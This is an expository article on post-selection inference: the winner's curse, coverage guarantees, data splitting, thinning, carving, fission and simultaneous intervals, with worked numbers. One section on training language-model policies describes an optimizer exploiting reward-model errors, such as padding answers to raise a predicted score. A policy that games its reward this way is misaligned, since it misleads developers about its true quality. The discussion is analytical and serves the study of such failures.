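# Post-selection inference and its guarantees for estimates chosen as the best

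## Why the best-looking estimate is too high, and what a guarantee about it can promise

Post-selection inference is the branch of statistics that deals with cases where an analyst uses the same data to choose a question and to answer it. The most common case is a comparison. A trial tests several treatments, or an engineer tries several prompts for a language model, and the write-up gives the result of whichever did best. That result tends to be too high. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse, and Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that it grows when there are many close competitors. The usual statements of uncertainty don't account for this bias because they assume the question was fixed before anyone saw the data.

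Data splitting, simultaneous inference, control of the false coverage rate, and conditional inference all correct for selection, but each gives a different guarantee. The differences are easy to miss without some vocabulary.

### Intervals and coverage

A candidate is any of the options under comparison. Each candidate has a true value, $\mu$, which nobody observes, and a reading, $X$, which equals $\mu$ plus random noise. The standard error is the typical size of that noise. If the noise is Gaussian (the bell curve), $X$ lands within 1.96 standard errors of $\mu$ 95% of the time, so the interval from $X - 1.96$ to $X + 1.96$, in units of the standard error, contains $\mu$ 95% of the time. This is the ordinary 95% confidence interval, and the probability that an interval contains the true value is its coverage. The 95% describes the procedure over many repetitions, in which the interval varies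 and $\mu$ stays fixed. The remaining 5% splits evenly between readings more than 1.96 standard errors too high and readings more than 1.96 standard errors too low.

Suppose ten candidates are each measured once, with independent Gaussian noise of standard error 1. The highest estimate is 3.0, the second highest is 2.0, and the other eight are lower. The ordinary 95% interval around the highest runs from 1.04 to 4.96. This would be solid evidence that the winner's true value is above zero if the analyst had singled out that candidate beforehand, because a candidate whose true value is zero gets an estimate of 3.0 or more with probability 0.13%. But the highest of ten such candidates' estimates is 3.0 or more with probability 1.3%, about ten times as often.

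### How large the winner's curse is

A short argument shows that the bias can never run the other way. Let $\hat{k}$ be the candidate with the highest reading and $k^*$ the candidate with the highest true value. The winner's reading is at least as high as the reading of $k^*$, which is correct on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\hat{k}}] \ge \mathbb{E}[X_{k^*}] = \mu_{k^*} \ge \mathbb{E}[\mu_{\hat{k}}].$$

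In decision analysis the same bias goes by the name that Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave it in their title.

Its size is easiest to compute when all $K$ candidates have the same true value, so that the winner wins by luck alone. The highest reading then exceeds the common true value by the maximum of $K$ standard normal variables. That maximum stays below $x$ only if all $K$ variables do, which has probability $\Phi(x)^K$, where $\Phi$ is the probability that one standard normal variable falls below $x$. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and its mean is

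$$K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

with $\varphi$ the bell curve itself. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general formula for any rank, of which this is the top one. It has to be evaluated numerically.

Coverage follows from the same reasoning. The ordinary interval misses whenever the highest reading is more than 1.96 above the true value. Each reading avoids this with probability 0.975, so all $K$ avoid it with probability $0.975^K$. (The interval can also miss from below, but only if every single reading is more than 1.96 too low, which is negligible beyond two candidates.)

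| Candidates, all equally good | Average excess of the highest reading, in standard errors | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 95% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 90% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 78% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 67% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8% |

In the row for two candidates, the estimate is too high by more than half a standard error on average, yet coverage is exactly 95%, since $0.975^2 - 0.025^2 = 0.95$. Nearly all of the misses are now on one side, but their total rate is unchanged. Correct coverage therefore does not prove that the estimate at the centre of the interval is unbiased.

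Subtracting 1.54 from the winner's 3.0 is the right correction only if the ten candidates are equally good. With two candidates whose true values lie $d$ standard errors apart, the bias is $0.56\,e^{-d^2/4}$, which is 0.44 when they are one standard error apart, 0.21 at two, and 0.01 at four. The bias shrinks because a clearly better candidate wins nearly every time, whether or not its reading was lucky. The readings give some information about how far apart the true values are, but not much in this example. The difference between two readings has a standard error of 1.41, so the gap of 1.0 between 3.0 and 2.0 would be ordinary even if the two candidates were equally good.

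What does hold whatever the true values are is a ceiling. The bias of the best of $K$ candidates is at most $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ standard errors. To see why, write $Z_k$ for the noise in reading $k$. The winner's noise is no larger than the largest noise of all, and for any positive $t$

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_k Z_k]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\max_k Z_k}\big] \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ_k}\big] = K e^{t^2/2}.$$

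Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and choosing $t = \sqrt{2\ln K}$ gives the bound. The noise can be correlated across candidates, but each candidate's error must be Gaussian with mean zero. The bound grows very slowly with $K$. The bias is at most about 5.3 standard errors for a million candidates and about 6.4 for a billion.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated how coverage depends on the true values. They generated 100 candidates with standard error 1, put an ordinary 90% interval around the highest estimate, and repeated this 2,000 times in each of three settings. (Because the level is 90%, these figures do not match the last row of the table.) With every true value at zero, the interval contained the selected candidate's true value in 0.85% of the datasets. Coverage rose to 77.9% with one candidate at 3.5 and the rest at zero, and to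 88.8% with that candidate at 7. The ordinary interval is thus most misleading when the selection is closest to random. Other kinds of selection also reduce coverage. When an algorithm split observations into two regions and the analyst reported the average of the higher one, ordinary 90% intervals covered the true value 35.8% of the time when there was no signal. For the difference between two groups formed by a clustering algorithm, coverage was 37.0%.

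Kuchibhotla, Kolassa and Kuffner, in *Post-Selection Inference*, quote Harold Hotelling's 1940 warning against picking the most significant of many results and treating it as though it were the only one examined. In a 1949 passage reproduced by Neufeld and colleagues, Tjalling Koopmans conceded that "we constantly take hints from the data regarding the choice of hypotheses" and that this affects the confidence a test deserves. Breiman (1992) called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community" in *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression*.

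Breiman considered regression, where the candidates are sets of predictor variables. He repeated an example of Colin Mallows's in which there are $M$ unrelated predictors, none with any real effect, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Mallows's own criterion for choosing among models still keeps about 16% of the predictors. Its estimate of the chosen model's error averages $-0.26M\sigma^2$, although the error is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative, and its true average is $0.58M\sigma^2$. The criterion gives a fair estimate for any set of predictors fixed in advance. It fails here only because the same data were used to choose the set and to estimate its error.

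### Unconditional and conditional coverage

The ordinary interval will not do, but it is difficult to define what a better one should achieve because, unlike an interval for a fixed candidate, it has no single true value to cover. The candidate reported as best depends on the noise, and another run of the same experiment might have selected a different one.

Some notation helps. A selection rule is a function that maps the data to the candidate reported; in the example it is "take the highest reading". Write $\hat{k}$ for its output, $C$ for the interval reported, and $1-\alpha$ for the level wanted, such as 95%. Unconditional coverage is the probability that the interval contains the true value of whichever candidate the rule picked, averaged over all the picks it might have made. An interval has it at level $1-\alpha$ if

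$$P(\mu_{\hat{k}} \in C) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Conditional coverage is the same probability computed only over the datasets on which one particular candidate won, and the requirement applies to each candidate separately:

$$P(\mu_{\hat{k}} \in C \mid \hat{k} = k) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } k \text{ that the rule can pick.}$$

The set of datasets on which the rule would have made the choice it made is the selection event. If candidate 7 is the winner that read 3.0, the selection event contains every dataset in which candidate 7 beats the other nine. (Hold the runner-up at 2.0 as well, and the winner's reading follows a normal distribution cut off below 2.0, which is the starting point for conditional intervals.)

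Conditional coverage implies unconditional coverage. Split the overall probability according to which candidate won, and use the fact that the chances of winning add up to one:

$$P(\mu_{\hat{k}} \in C) = \sum_k P(\mu_{\hat{k}} \in C \mid \hat{k}=k)\,P(\hat{k}=k)$$
$$\ge (1-\alpha)\sum_k P(\hat{k}=k) = 1-\alpha.$$

Unconditional coverage does not guarantee coverage conditional on which candidate wins. Suppose one candidate wins 95% of the time, and an interval always covers the winner's true value when that candidate wins but never when another does. Its unconditional coverage is 95%, but its coverage is zero given that any other candidate wins.

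Something similar happens to the ordinary interval. In a further simulation, Neufeld and colleagues gave one candidate a true value of 4 and the others zero. The 90% interval covered the winner's true value 85.2% of the time overall. It did so 93.6% of the time when the truly best candidate won, but never when another candidate won. These figures imply that the best candidate won about 91% of the time.

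Statisticians disagree about which of the two guarantees to aim for. Zrnic and Fithian seek the unconditional one, while Neufeld and colleagues argue for the conditional one but concede that it can be so strict that it leaves almost no power to detect anything.

### How an optimizer differs from a statistician

Both definitions apply to any selection rule. Increasingly, the selection is done by an optimizer, an automatic procedure that searches for the candidate with the highest measured score. One important case is the training of a policy, which is a rule, possibly random, that maps a situation to an action, as a language model maps a prompt to a response. People cannot grade every response, so developers collect a limited number of judgements and use them to fit a reward model, which predicts how good a response is. The optimizer then adjusts the policy step by step to increase the predicted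 reward. The final policy is a winner in the same sense as the candidate that read 3.0, and its average predicted reward is the winner's reading. The true reward, which the reward model is meant to predict, corresponds to $\mu$. Four differences matter when applying the statistical guarantees to this setting.

An optimizer produces candidates as it goes, modifying each one in response to its score, so nobody has listed them in advance. Kuchibhotla and colleagues begin their general formulation with a universe of all the selections that the analyst could make. That universe may be enormous, such as every subset of a set of variables, but it is fixed before the analysis starts. One can still name a universe for an optimizer, such as every policy that a given neural network could represent, but that set is effectively infinite, so $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ no longer provides a ceiling.

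The rule that selects a trained policy may also be impossible to write down. If the rule is "take the highest reading", a statistician can work out the selection event, which is the set of datasets that would have led to the same choice. Human analysts cannot always state their rule either. Kuchibhotla and colleagues count as selection the informal reading of plots, and even changing a model because its conclusion was unexpected. A trained policy depends on the random starting point, the order of the data, the step size and when an engineer stopped the run. The code records all of this, but nobody can describe the set of datasets that would have led to the same policy. If any small change in the data yields a slightly different policy, that set may contain little more than the observed dataset, and conditioning on it would leave no randomness to learn from.

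The optimizer also uses the same data many times, whereas the ten-candidate comparison happens once. In training, it scores a batch of responses, changes the policy and scores again, perhaps for thousands of rounds. The reward model is always fitted to the same judgements, so the candidates in each later round depend on the noise that favoured those of earlier rounds. Analysts also revise their choices, and some statistical methods allow any number of revisions, provided that every choice stays inside the universe fixed at the start. Whether an optimizer meets this condition depends on whether anyone could state a usable universe for it.

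Finally, an optimizer exploits errors in the measure it optimizes. In the ten-candidate example the errors are fresh noise, so if the winner is measured again, the new error is as likely to be low as high. A reward model repeats the same errors each time it scores. If it overrates long answers, for example, a policy can raise its score by writing longer ones. Ten existing treatments stay the same while a statistician compares them, but an optimizer changes the policy to increase its score, whether the increase comes from better responses or from a mistake in the reward model. Scoring the final policy on new prompts with the same reward model reproduces the mistake, so an interval can have perfect coverage for the predicted reward and still miss the true one.

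## Data splitting

In data splitting, the analyst divides the data into two parts, chooses a candidate using only the first, and computes an ordinary estimate and interval for it from the second. The second step doesn't use the selection rule, so the method works even when nobody can write that rule down, as with a trained policy. Neufeld and colleagues trace the idea back at least to work by Cox in 1975. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014) point out in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* that geneticists already work this way when they use one group of people to find promising places in the genome and a second group to confirm them.

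### Why the ordinary interval works again

Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the two parts, and let $\hat{k} = s(D_1)$ be the candidate chosen by the selection rule $s$. Let $C_k(D_2)$ be the ordinary interval for candidate $k$, computed from $D_2$. For any candidate fixed in advance, this interval contains $\mu_k$ with probability $1-\alpha$.

Now suppose the first part has come out as some particular dataset $d$. The choice $s(d)$ is then one definite candidate with nothing random left in it. Because the two parts are independent, knowing that $D_1 = d$ tells us nothing about $D_2$. The interval is therefore an ordinary interval for a fixed candidate:

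$$P\big(\mu_{\hat{k}} \in C_{\hat{k}}(D_2) \mid D_1 = d\big) = P\big(\mu_{s(d)} \in C_{s(d)}(D_2)\big) = 1-\alpha.$$

This holds for every $d$, so averaging over all the datasets $d$ that lead to candidate $k$ gives conditional coverage for $k$, which implies unconditional coverage. By the same argument, the second-part estimate for the chosen candidate equals that candidate's true value on average, so it is free of the winner's curse.

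The proof uses no property of the rule $s$, which can be a glance at a plot, a hunch, or a million steps of training on $D_1$. If the rule involves random numbers, we can count those as part of $D_1$. The candidates don't have to be listed beforehand, which matters for an optimizer that generates them as it runs. Fithian and colleagues suggest imagining that the first part of the data arrived before the second, so that the question was already fixed when the second part arrived.

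### What the argument assumes

If each reading in the ten-candidate example is an average of 100 measurements, each half of the data gives an average of 50 measurements for every candidate, with a standard error of 1.41 instead of 1.

The two parts must be independent. If the ten candidates are equally good, the highest first-half average is too high by 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 on average. When a candidate's errors in the two halves have correlation $\rho$, its second-half average is too high by a fraction $\rho$ of that excess, so a correlation of 0.3 leaves the second-half estimate 0.65 too high on average. Errors are often correlated when measurements are taken close together in time, or when a test set has near-duplicate questions on both sides of the split. Kuchibhotla and colleagues call splitting invalid for dependent data. They cite one extension to weak dependence, but they don't consider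 the theory mature enough for general use.

Data splitting also works only if the analyst picks the winner without seeing the second part. Suppose the analyst picks it from all 100 measurements and only then sets half of them aside to confirm it. The luck that raised the full average is equally likely to be in either half, so the average of the half set aside is still too high by 1.54, as much as the full average.

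The analyst can use the second part of the data only once. Kuchibhotla and colleagues describe how tempting a second use can be when a regression model chosen on the first part has coefficients on the second part that contradict what the analyst knows about the process. If the analyst then picks another model, the second part has influenced the choice and the proof no longer applies.

Finally, the held-out data must measure the quantity the analyst cares about, because the interval covers only what those data measure. They may measure a treatment's effect in one hospital's patients when the question is about all patients, or a reward model's prediction when the question is about the true reward. If the quantity measured differs from the intended one by one standard error of the held-out average, a 95% interval covers the intended value only 83% of the time. Quadrupling the held-out data lowers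 this to 48%, because the interval shrinks by half and the discrepancy stays the same.

### What splitting costs

An average over half the data has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as an average over all of it, so the half-width of the 95% interval in the ten-candidate example grows from 1.96 to 2.77. A Bonferroni correction, which widens all ten intervals so that the chosen one has at least 95% coverage however it is chosen, gives 2.81. If the analyst uses a share $\varepsilon$ of the data to choose, the half-width after splitting is $1.96/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$.

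Splitting also makes the choice worse, because it uses only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data. Suppose nine of the ten candidates are equal and the tenth is better by two standard errors of the full-data estimate. The probability of selecting the best candidate is then $\int \Phi(x + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon})^9\,\varphi(x)\,dx$.

| Share of data used for choosing | Chance of choosing the best candidate | Half-width of the 95% interval |
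|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 2.19 |
| 50% | 48% | 2.77 |
| 80% | 61% | 4.38 |
| 100% | 67% | no held-out data left |

No split is best for every purpose. A company that will deploy the winner whatever the interval shows should use more of the data for choosing, while a regulator who needs to know how well the winner works should use more for estimating. Kuchibhotla and colleagues find no clear guidance on split sizes in the literature, and most analysts use halves. They still recommend splitting wherever it applies, because they consider complete freedom in choosing worth an increase in interval width by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$.

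Another drawback is that the random split affects which candidate is selected, and therefore which quantity is estimated. Two analysts with the same data and the same rule can report on different candidates, and both of their intervals will be valid. When Kuchibhotla and colleagues applied stepwise regression (which adds or drops variables one at a time) to a dataset of Boston house prices, it selected 11 variables using the full data and 10 using a random half. Averaging over many splits reduces noise when every split estimates the same quantity, but here each split may estimate a different one.

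### Data thinning: splitting a single measurement

In the original example, each candidate had a single measurement, which cannot be split. If the analyst puts candidate 4's measurement in the first part, the second part contains no information about $\mu_4$, and if it goes in the second part, candidate 4 cannot be selected. Neufeld and colleagues note that ordinary splitting doesn't apply here.

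The way out is to split the reading itself, by adding noise. Let $X$ be a Gaussian reading with mean $\mu$ and known variance $\sigma^2$. Pick a share $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, draw fresh noise $\zeta$ from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$, and set

$$X^{(1)} = \varepsilon X + \zeta, \qquad X^{(2)} = (1-\varepsilon)X - \zeta.$$

The two pieces add up to $X$. Their means are $\varepsilon\mu$ and $(1-\varepsilon)\mu$. The variance of the first is $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2 = \varepsilon\sigma^2$, and by the same sum the variance of the second is $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$. Their covariance is

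$$\mathrm{Cov}(X^{(1)}, X^{(2)}) = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{Var}(X) - \mathrm{Var}(\zeta)$$
$$= \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2 - \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2 = 0.$$

The noise in $X$ contributes positively to the covariance of $X^{(1)}$ and $X^{(2)}$, and $\zeta$ contributes negatively. The variance of $\zeta$ makes the two contributions cancel. Because jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, $X^{(1)}$ and $X^{(2)}$ are independent even though both come from the same reading.

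The analyst thins every candidate's reading with its own draw of $\zeta$, chooses the candidate with the highest $X^{(1)}$, and estimates its true value by $X^{(2)}/(1-\varepsilon)$, which has variance $\sigma^2/(1-\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the interval has a half-width of 2.77, the same as for splitting in half. If the draws of $\zeta$ for the candidates with readings of 3.0 and 2.0 are −0.4 and +0.3, their first pieces are 1.1 and 1.3, so the runner-up now wins (provided the other eight stay lower). Its second piece is 0.7, so the estimate is 1.4 and the interval runs from −1.37 to 4.17. A different draw could have kept the original winner. Some readers will find this dependence on chance uncomfortable, but a random split of the data has it too.

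Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues extended the trick well beyond the Gaussian case in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023). Their method applies when adding independent variables from a family gives another member of the family. An observation could then have arisen as the sum of two independent pieces, and the method randomly draws two pieces that add up to it. With a Poisson count, for example, each counted event goes into the first piece with probability $\varepsilon$ and into the second otherwise. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) treats both thinning and ordinary data splitting as special cases of one construction.

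The analyst has to know $\sigma^2$ before drawing the noise. If the analyst uses $\tilde\sigma^2$ instead, the covariance between the pieces is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(\sigma^2 - \tilde\sigma^2)$. With too little added noise, the pieces are positively correlated and some of the winner's curse remains. With ten equally good candidates, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, guessing a variance of 0.5 leaves the final estimate 0.63 too high on average, against 1.54 with no correction. Too much noise biases the estimate downward. A single reading per candidate gives little information about $\sigma^2$, so the value usually has to come from other data. García Rasines reports in the lecture slides *Selective Inference* that plugging in a reasonably accurate estimate works quite well in practice.

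### How the information is shared out

Fisher information gives an exact measure of the trade-off between choosing and estimating. It measures how much a piece of data reveals about an unknown parameter, and it adds up across independent pieces. For a Gaussian variable with mean $a\mu$ and variance $v$, the information about $\mu$ is $a^2/v$. One full reading therefore has information $1/\sigma^2$, the first thinned piece has $\varepsilon^2/(\varepsilon\sigma^2) = \varepsilon/\sigma^2$, and the second has $(1-\varepsilon)/\sigma^2$. The two pieces' information sums to $1/\sigma^2$, so thinning by itself loses no information.

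Splitting a set of similar, independent observations divides the information in the same shares as thinning does. In their 2023 paper on thinning, Neufeld and colleagues compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated datasets, each with 100 observations and 20 variables, 5 of which had real effects. The two methods found variables with real effects, and then confirmed them, at nearly identical rates.

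Sample splitting and thinning perform differently when some observations are far more informative than others. In a regression, an observation with an extreme predictor value can hold most of the information about the slope. A random split puts that observation entirely in one part, whereas thinning always puts a share $\varepsilon$ of every observation into the first part. Neufeld and colleagues repeated the comparison with 42 observations, one of them extreme, and thinning did better. Uneven splits also make intervals wider on average, because width depends on the reciprocal of the information, so losing information widens an interval more than gaining the same amount narrows it.

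Adding noise to the data instead of splitting it can also improve the selection itself. García Rasines compared the two approaches on simulated regressions with 200 observations and 1,000 candidate variables, using half the information for selection. The selection method was built on the lasso, a regression method whose penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero and so selects variables. The normalised rate of correct discoveries was 0.49 after splitting and 0.82 after adding noise. With only 30 variables and another selection method, where halving the number of observations did less harm, the figures were 0.90 and 0.94.

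### Data carving: using what is left of the first part

Both splitting and thinning throw away the whole first part once the choice is made. But the choice uses very little of it. Knowing that candidate 7 won is much less than knowing all ten first-part averages, and the argument for validity only requires the analyst to give up the knowledge that went into the choice. The total information breaks into three terms:

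$$I(D_1, D_2) = I(\hat{k}) + \mathbb{E}\big[I(D_1 \mid \hat{k})\big] + I(D_2).$$

Selection uses up the first term. Splitting uses only the last term for estimation and wastes the middle one. Data carving, which Fithian and colleagues introduced, recovers the middle term. The analyst still chooses on the first part, but then estimates from both parts, using the distribution of all the data conditional on the selection event.

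Fithian and colleagues give an example with two independent readings $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ of the same $\mu$, each with variance 1, where the analyst reports on $\mu$ only if $Y_1$ exceeds 3. Splitting uses the interval $Y_2 \pm 1.96$ and has information 1 whatever $\mu$ is. Carving uses the sum $Y_1 + Y_2$ conditional on $Y_1 > 3$. Its information is the conditional variance of that sum, which is about 1.07 if $\mu = 0$, 1.36 if $\mu = 3$ and 1.89 if $\mu = 5$. When $\mu$ is far below 3, any $Y_1$ that exceeds 3 is probably just above it and adds almost no information about $\mu$. When $\mu$ is far above 3, the condition excludes almost nothing, so both readings contribute almost fully and the splitting interval is about 41% longer than it needs to be. Fithian and colleagues prove that tests using data splitting are nearly always inadmissible, meaning that some other test has the same error guarantee,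 is never less likely to detect a real effect, and is sometimes more likely to.

Carving, however, gives up the best feature of splitting, which is that the selection rule need not be described. Carving uses a distribution conditional on the selection event, so that event must be written down explicitly and the calculation redone for every new rule. This rules it out for informal exploration and, for now, for a trained policy. Carving also depends more on the noise model, because truncating a distribution in its tail magnifies small errors in its shape. Panigrahi (2023) writes in *Carving model-free inference* that carving had been justified only for parametric models such as the Gaussian, and develops large-sample theory to extend it.

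Carving after an ordinary split can even produce intervals of infinite expected length. García Rasines shows that this happens when each observation carries information only about its own mean and the target combines means from both parts of the data. The held-out observations then can't help estimate the means of the observations used for selection, and selection has truncated those observations. If the analyst instead selects on a noisy copy of all the data and then carves, the problem disappears and the interval is never longer than the one from thinning.

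A simulation in the review by Neufeld and colleagues shows these differences. An algorithm sorted 200 observations into four regions, and each method gave a 90% interval for the average in each region. All the corrected methods achieved 90% coverage. Splitting sometimes left a region with no held-out observations, so the only valid interval was the entire number line. Thinning always gave finite intervals. For the same quality of choice, carving after a randomized choice gave narrower intervals than splitting or thinning, and its intervals narrowed further as the signal grew stronger. The simulation gave every method the true noise variance, which makes all of them except splitting look better than they otherwise would, since splitting doesn't need it.

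### Data fission

Thinning does not work for a single yes/no outcome, such as whether a model answered one question correctly, because no procedure can split it into two independent and informative pieces. Data fission, proposed by Leiner and colleagues, does not require independence. The analyst creates two pieces so that the distribution of the second given the first has a known form, uses the first piece to make the selection, and then estimates from the second using that conditional distribution.

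For a yes/no outcome, the first piece can be a copy of the outcome that the analyst flips with probability 0.2, and the second piece can be the outcome itself. Suppose the true chance of a yes is 0.7. If the copy is yes, the chance that the outcome is yes rises to $0.56/(0.56+0.06) = 0.90$, and if the copy is no, it falls to $0.14/(0.14+0.24) = 0.37$. Seeing the copy multiplies or divides the odds of a yes by 4, whatever the true chance is. An analyst who used the copies to make a choice can therefore correct for having seen them, and the correction doesn't depend on how the choice was made.

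Estimation is the hard step in fission. An accuracy score averages the chances of a correct answer over questions of different difficulty, but the factor of 4 acts on the odds of each question separately, so averaging the outcomes and then undoing that factor gives the wrong answer. Neufeld and colleagues report that the quantity of interest is often hard to separate from the conditional distribution in this way, that standard software can't do the calculation, and that fission gives the analyst less control than splitting or thinning over how the information is divided between the two pieces. When there are many independent questions per candidate, it is simpler to hold some out.

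## Simultaneous inference over all candidates

Data splitting holds back part of the data when choosing a candidate. Simultaneous inference instead uses all the data both to choose and to estimate, which requires wider intervals. Every candidate gets an interval, and the intervals are wide enough that, with probability 95%, all of them contain their true values at once (simultaneous coverage).

### Why the selection rule doesn't matter

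Let $C_1, \dots, C_K$ be intervals with simultaneous coverage $1-\alpha$. Take any dataset on which every interval contains its true value. Whichever candidate the analyst picks, its interval is one of the $K$, so it contains its true value too. Therefore

$$P(\mu_{\hat{k}} \in C_{\hat{k}}) \ge P(\mu_k \in C_k \text{ for every } k) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The proof does not depend on how the analyst chose $\hat{k}$. The analyst can look at all the data, try several selection rules, deliberately search for the best number, or switch to another candidate because the first interval was disappointing. The analyst can also report three candidates instead of one, since the guarantee covers all the intervals simultaneously.

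An analyst who wants to allow every selection rule needs simultaneous coverage. Kuchibhotla and colleagues point out that some selection rule always turns the first inequality into an equality. One such rule picks a candidate whose interval misses its true value whenever there is one. Nobody can follow this rule without knowing the true values, except when they are all zero and the intervals are equally wide. In that case, the rule amounts to reporting the estimate farthest from zero, which is roughly what a researcher does when looking for a significant result.

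### Bonferroni intervals, and when splitting beats them

The simplest way to get simultaneous coverage is to give each of the $K$ intervals a miss probability of $\alpha/K$. The probability that at least one of them misses is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities, so

$$P(\text{some interval misses}) \le K \cdot \frac{\alpha}{K} = \alpha.$$

With ten candidates and $\alpha = 5\%$, the Bonferroni correction lets each interval miss 0.5% of the time, or 0.25% on each side, which gives a half-width of 2.81. The interval around the winner's estimate of 3.0 then runs from 0.19 to 5.81, whereas the ordinary one started at 1.04, so the winner's true value is still distinguishable from zero, but barely.

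If the candidates' errors are independent, $K$ intervals that each miss with probability $a$ all cover with probability exactly $(1-a)^K$. Setting this to 0.95 for ten candidates gives $a = 0.51\%$ and a half-width of 2.80 standard errors, compared with 0.50% and 2.81 under Bonferroni. Bonferroni intervals are therefore almost no wider than necessary under independence. The excess is larger when errors are strongly correlated. For example, ten slight rewordings of one prompt, tested on the same questions, have nearly the same error, so a half-width not far above 1.96 would be enough for all of them.

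Kuchibhotla and colleagues describe how to find the right half-width in such cases by resampling. The analyst resamples the observed data many times with replacement, records each time the largest standardised gap between any candidate's new estimate and its original one, and uses the 95th percentile of these maxima to set the half-width. Resampling whole blocks of observations makes the method work for data that are dependent over time, for which splitting is difficult.

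The next table compares Bonferroni with data splitting. Its last column gives the share of the data that an analyst could use for selection when splitting and still get an interval as short as Bonferroni's.

| Candidates | Bonferroni half-width | Exact half-width if independent | Share available for choosing at the same width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 24% |
| 10 | 2.81 | 2.80 | 51% |
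| 100 | 3.48 | 3.47 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 4.05 | 77% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 | 5.45 | 87% |

Splitting the data in half gives a half-width of 2.772 however many candidates there are. Bonferroni gives 2.734 for eight candidates and 2.773 for nine, so the split interval is shorter from nine candidates on. (With the exact calculation for independent candidates, it is shorter from ten on.) Bonferroni has the advantage that the analyst chooses with all the data, which in the earlier example raised the chance of finding the best candidate from 48% to 67%. But with a thousand candidates, an analyst who splits the data can use three quarters of it to choose and still report a shorter interval than Bonferroni's.

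### Regression after any variable selection

In regression, an analyst with $p$ possible predictors picks some of them, fits a model and reports the coefficients. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) gives simultaneous intervals for this case. According to *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018), this was the first proposal that stays valid however the analyst uses the data to select the variables.

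Berk and colleagues define a coefficient's target separately for each submodel, meaning each subset of the variables. The target $\beta_{j\cdot M}$ is the coefficient of variable $j$ in the best linear approximation to the average response that uses only the variables in submodel $M$. The approximation can be poor, and no submodel has to be true. The same variable can have quite different targets in different submodels. Berk and colleagues give the example of a high-tech gadget that younger people are less likely to buy overall but more likely to buy at any fixed level of income. The coefficient of age then changes sign when income enters the model. Both coefficients are correct, because the first compares people regardless of income and the second compares people with the same income.

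A candidate is therefore a pair, a variable and a submodel that contains it. Each variable belongs to $2^{p-1}$ submodels, so there are $p\,2^{p-1}$ candidates. Let $t_{j\cdot M}$ be the error of the estimate of $\beta_{j\cdot M}$ divided by its standard error. Berk and colleagues define the constant $K_{\text{PoSI}}$ (for post-selection inference) as the smallest number satisfying

$$P\Big(\max_{M}\max_{j \in M} |t_{j\cdot M}| \le K_{\text{PoSI}}\Big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

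and use it in place of 1.96. The proof for arbitrary selection rules then applies unchanged, whether the analyst used the lasso, studied plots or tried both and changed course. The constant depends on the predictor values but not on the true coefficients or the selection rule. The method assumes Gaussian noise of equal variance, and it needs one estimate of that variance that does not come from the selected submodel, since the selection would distort it.

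**Two correlated variables.** *Valid Post-Selection Inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2012), an earlier draft of the same paper, illustrates where the constant comes from using two predictors with correlation 0.71, whose vectors form a 45° angle. There are four candidates, because each variable can appear alone or adjusted for the other. If the noise variance is known, each $t_{j\cdot M}$ is the noise measured along one direction in a plane. For a variable alone, that direction is its own vector's, and for an adjusted variable, it is perpendicular to the other variable's vector. With the variables at 0° and 45°, the four directions are 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°.

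All four errors stay below $K$ if the noise lands inside a regular octagon whose sides are at distance $K$ from the centre. Gaussian noise in a plane lands farther than $r$ from the centre with probability $e^{-r^2/2}$, equally in every direction. At an angle $\phi$ from the nearest of the four lines, the side is at distance $K/\cos\phi$, so

$$P(\text{outside}) = \frac{8}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/8} e^{-K^2/(2\cos^2\phi)}\,d\phi.$$

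Setting this to 0.05 gives $K = 2.39$, compared with 2.24 for two uncorrelated variables and 2.50 for a Bonferroni correction over four candidates. If neither variable has any effect and the analyst reports the most significant of the four coefficients, the ordinary 95% interval covers the true value 86.8% of the time, while the interval using $K = 2.39$ covers it exactly 95% of the time.

The same design shows why the definition of the target matters. Suppose the first variable has a coefficient of 0 when both variables are in the model, and the second has a coefficient of 1.5 (with predictor vectors of length 1 and noise variance 1). A routine significance test drops the second variable 81.5% of the time. In the smaller model, the first variable partly stands in for the missing one, so its target is $0.71 \times 1.5 = 1.06$. When the second variable is dropped, the interval with 2.39 contains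 1.06 about 98% of the time but contains 0 only 91% of the time. The method therefore gives no guarantee to an analyst who wants to know the effect of the first variable with the second held fixed. Berk and colleagues accept this because they use regression to describe associations, not to identify causes.

**How the constant grows.** If the variables are all uncorrelated with one another (an orthogonal design), adjusting for other variables doesn't change a variable's coefficient, so there are only $p$ distinct coefficients. The constant then equals the exact half-width for $p$ independent candidates, which grows like $\sqrt{2\log p}$.

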